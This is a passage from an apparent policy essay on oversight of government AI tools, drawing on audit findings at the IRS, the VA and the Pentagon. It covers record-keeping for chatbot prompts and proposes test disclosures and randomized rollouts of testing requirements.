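Britain, like America, makes exceptions for intelligence work. Government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, including how well the model performs, but they can leave out tools on national-security grounds. Publishing these records became mandatory in 2024, but by January 2025 the government had published only 33, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Police forces don't have to take part, so the rule wouldn't have made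 West Midlands Police disclose its use of Copilot.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on accuracy. Companies that sell high-risk systems must make them appropriately accurate and state their level of accuracy in the instructions. But the act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A face-recognition program that detectives use to identify burglars would therefore be covered, while a version reserved for an intelligence service's own work would be exempt. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

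### What auditors found in civilian agencies

A civilian agency can have a duty to test its AI and still keep few records of testing. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that one of five cases had documents describing the testing procedures and the other four had no testing documents. IRS staff said they had checked the quality of the data. Managers admitted that better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they hadn't made it a priority.

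Five cases are too few to prove that the IRS's tools are inaccurate, and the missing documents concerned whether the data were fit for use, which is only one part of whether the answers are right. But if a check isn't written down, nobody can repeat it after the model changes or tell how careful it was.

The IRS agreed with the findings and said it would complete impact assessments for high-impact tools it was already using by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. Without waivers, the IRS should have stopped using those tools in April. Bracken mentions no tool that the IRS switched off, so this requirement, OMB's strongest penalty, appears to have had little effect here.

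The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported in 2026 that clinicians were using general-purpose chatbots to draft clinical notes outside the safeguards for high-impact AI. The department's health service also had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks of these tools.

A rule that depends on whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision will tend to miss tools that supply the facts on which people then decide. A chatbot that drafts medical notes could escape rules written for diagnostic tools because drafting looks like clerical work. But if it leaves out a drug allergy, the next doctor may prescribe that drug. Similarly, an AI summary of intercepts doesn't make a decision, but if it omits an important fact, everyone who reads it may decide wrongly.

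These two cases show that a written duty, a deadline and an independent inspector don't guarantee a documented test, but not how often intelligence agencies test their tools. The CIA might do better, because its analysts are used to colleagues challenging their sources. It might also do worse, because the people affected by its tools' errors are less able to report them. A taxpayer can appeal against a wrong decision and a patient can complain about a wrong note, but a foreign official whose telephone call the software mistranslated will never find out. Intelligence agencies also don't publish inventories of their AI, so outsiders can't notice when a tool is missing.

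### What auditors found at the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) provides better evidence about defence in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February. GAO examined who was applying the Pentagon's Responsible AI principles, which are meant to make its systems safe and trustworthy.

Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI positions. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Its managers said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that officials in four parts of the department had problems during that time that "would have benefited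 from collaboration". The council has resumed its meetings but still has no charter.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, four respondents said that none of the requirements for their case matched the Responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output. Ten selected cases can't establish a rate for all 378, and a programme could have excellent tests that it doesn't label as Responsible AI. Still, the people responsible for a system ought to know whether anyone is monitoring it. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and fix the staffing.

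GAO's work also shows that the independent testing office was already short of staff before Hegseth cut it. The cuts are usually reported as a reduction from 94 people to 46. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts and that Hegseth ordered it down to 30. Staffing has since partly recovered.

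What one office learns about a product may not reach the next buyer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, along with GSA, require officials to collect lessons from their AI purchases systematically. All four agreed. Collecting these lessons would be among the cheapest improvements available, and one agency's test of a chatbot could save the others weeks.

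### The investigations the senators asked for

Since the senators' September letter, there has been no public report of an inspector general opening an investigation into Minab or the Chinese ship as an AI failure. This is weak evidence that there is no such investigation, because inspectors general don't announce every investigation, particularly when the subject is classified.

A wider inquiry was already under way. *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026) reported in June that the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the foreign-aid agency USAID would conduct a comprehensive review of the war. The Minab strike would be an obvious subject, but the review could describe it in detail without establishing which software ranked the target or what information it had about the building. The senators also wanted to know about undisclosed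 failures, and finding those requires someone to search the logs.

### When AI output becomes a record

That search is possible only if the logs exist. Representatives Raskin and Garcia asked the White House for a closed-door briefing by 11 November 2026 on how it keeps chatbot prompts and answers. Wilkinson reports that they also asked about vendor contracts, cybersecurity, how the White House detects violations, and any past chatbot incidents that had raised concerns.

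Their claim that these are presidential records rests on the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Under separate National Archives rules, agencies should keep AI prompts and results if they rely on them in a decision, use them to conduct official business or put them into an agency system. Each agency judges when a use has gone beyond personal convenience.

This leaves a gap in a central part of intelligence work. An analyst who asks a chatbot for three explanations of a troop build-up, then writes the assessment unaided, might honestly consider the exchange a convenience. Yet those explanations may have determined what the analyst looked for, and the record would contain the assessment without mentioning the chatbot.

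Investigators need the prompt as well as the answer because a bad question can produce a bad answer. If an official asked how a shipment was helping a weapons programme, the model may have built its answer on that assumption, and in that case retraining officials would help more than replacing the model. Investigators also need the model's version and the documents it retrieved. Repeating the question a year later is no substitute for these records, since the seller will have changed the model by then, and even an unchanged model can answer differently. The West Midlands football match case remains unexplained because such material is not public.

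Storage is a poor reason for not keeping the text. If half a million people each had 20 exchanges a day, at 5 kilobytes per exchange, a year of text would take up about 18 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Security is a better objection, because a complete log of what American analysts are asking would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service that stole it. Analysts may also stop testing odd ideas if they expect an inspector to read every question. Agencies could deal with much of this by encrypting the logs, deleting routine ones after a few years and requiring a stated reason to open them.

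### The objection that rules produce paperwork

Officials who want faster adoption say rules like these are the reason government fell behind. In a White House statement (2025), federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia praised OMB's two 2025 memoranda, which replaced stricter ones from the Biden administration, and blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

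Reporting to Congress takes a lot of staff time. Congress required about 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described loading the papers for one report into an AI tool and getting a draft in five hours instead of 200. If the tool saved 195 hours on every report, the total would be about 273,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of some 130 people.

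The example also supports the critics' deeper complaint. If software can write a compliance report in an afternoon, the report is weak evidence that anyone did the work it describes. An agency could have a chatbot draft an impact assessment for another chatbot, and a busy official might approve it after barely reading it. Michael gave no error rate for the drafts. Congress would want one because it uses these reports to oversee the Pentagon.

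The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) replies that risk assessments, inventories and ways to appeal help build trust in government AI. They may, but an agency can also, by publishing an impressive form, gain trust it hasn't earned, just as an unsupported claim of testing won over some of the West Point cadets.

A better reply is that the rules could require less paperwork and more measurement. A single page can hold the result of a two-week test on old intercepts: the tool's version, the task, the sample, the number of serious errors and the limit set beforehand. An agency can't honestly use a chatbot to write that page unless somebody has run the test. OMB asks for much more text than this but doesn't clearly ask for the number of serious errors.

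The objection is strongest for low-risk tools, where even a two-week test may be a greater burden than the errors it prevents. M-25-21 already exempts most of these tools from its heaviest duties, which apply only to high-impact uses. The objection is weakest for targeting and warning, where Trump's own memorandum calls for rigorous testing and the remaining dispute is whether anyone must finish that testing before the tool goes into use.

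### The disclosures that would show whether rules work

OMB could start by publishing how many high-impact tools each civilian agency has, how many it tested before deployment, and how many have waivers. The most revealing figure would be how many tools an agency rejected, delayed or withdrew because of a test. If hundreds of tests led to none of these actions, either every product performed very well or the results didn't affect agencies' decisions. Reviewers could quickly find out which by reading a random sample of the test reports.

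Intelligence agencies could give the same counts to the congressional committees that oversee them and publish the totals. The totals wouldn't reveal to an enemy which tool is used to read whose mail. The White House could also say whether the policy due in September exists and release the unclassified parts.

None of this would prove that the rules make analysis more accurate, since careful agencies may both test more and make fewer mistakes. If the new policy on national security systems requires testing, officials could find out by introducing the requirement office by office, in random order, over a year. Auditors who didn't know which offices had started could then compare the rate of serious errors in finished reports from offices with and without the requirement. They would need somewhat more than the 2,300 reports of each kind that a random audit needs, because reports from the same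 office tend to be alike.

If errors fell in the offices that had started testing, the delay would have had some benefit, and Congress would have good reason to make testing a legal duty that a board can't waive. If the offices filled in the forms but errors stayed the same, officials should scrap the forms and find out whether anyone had acted on the test results.
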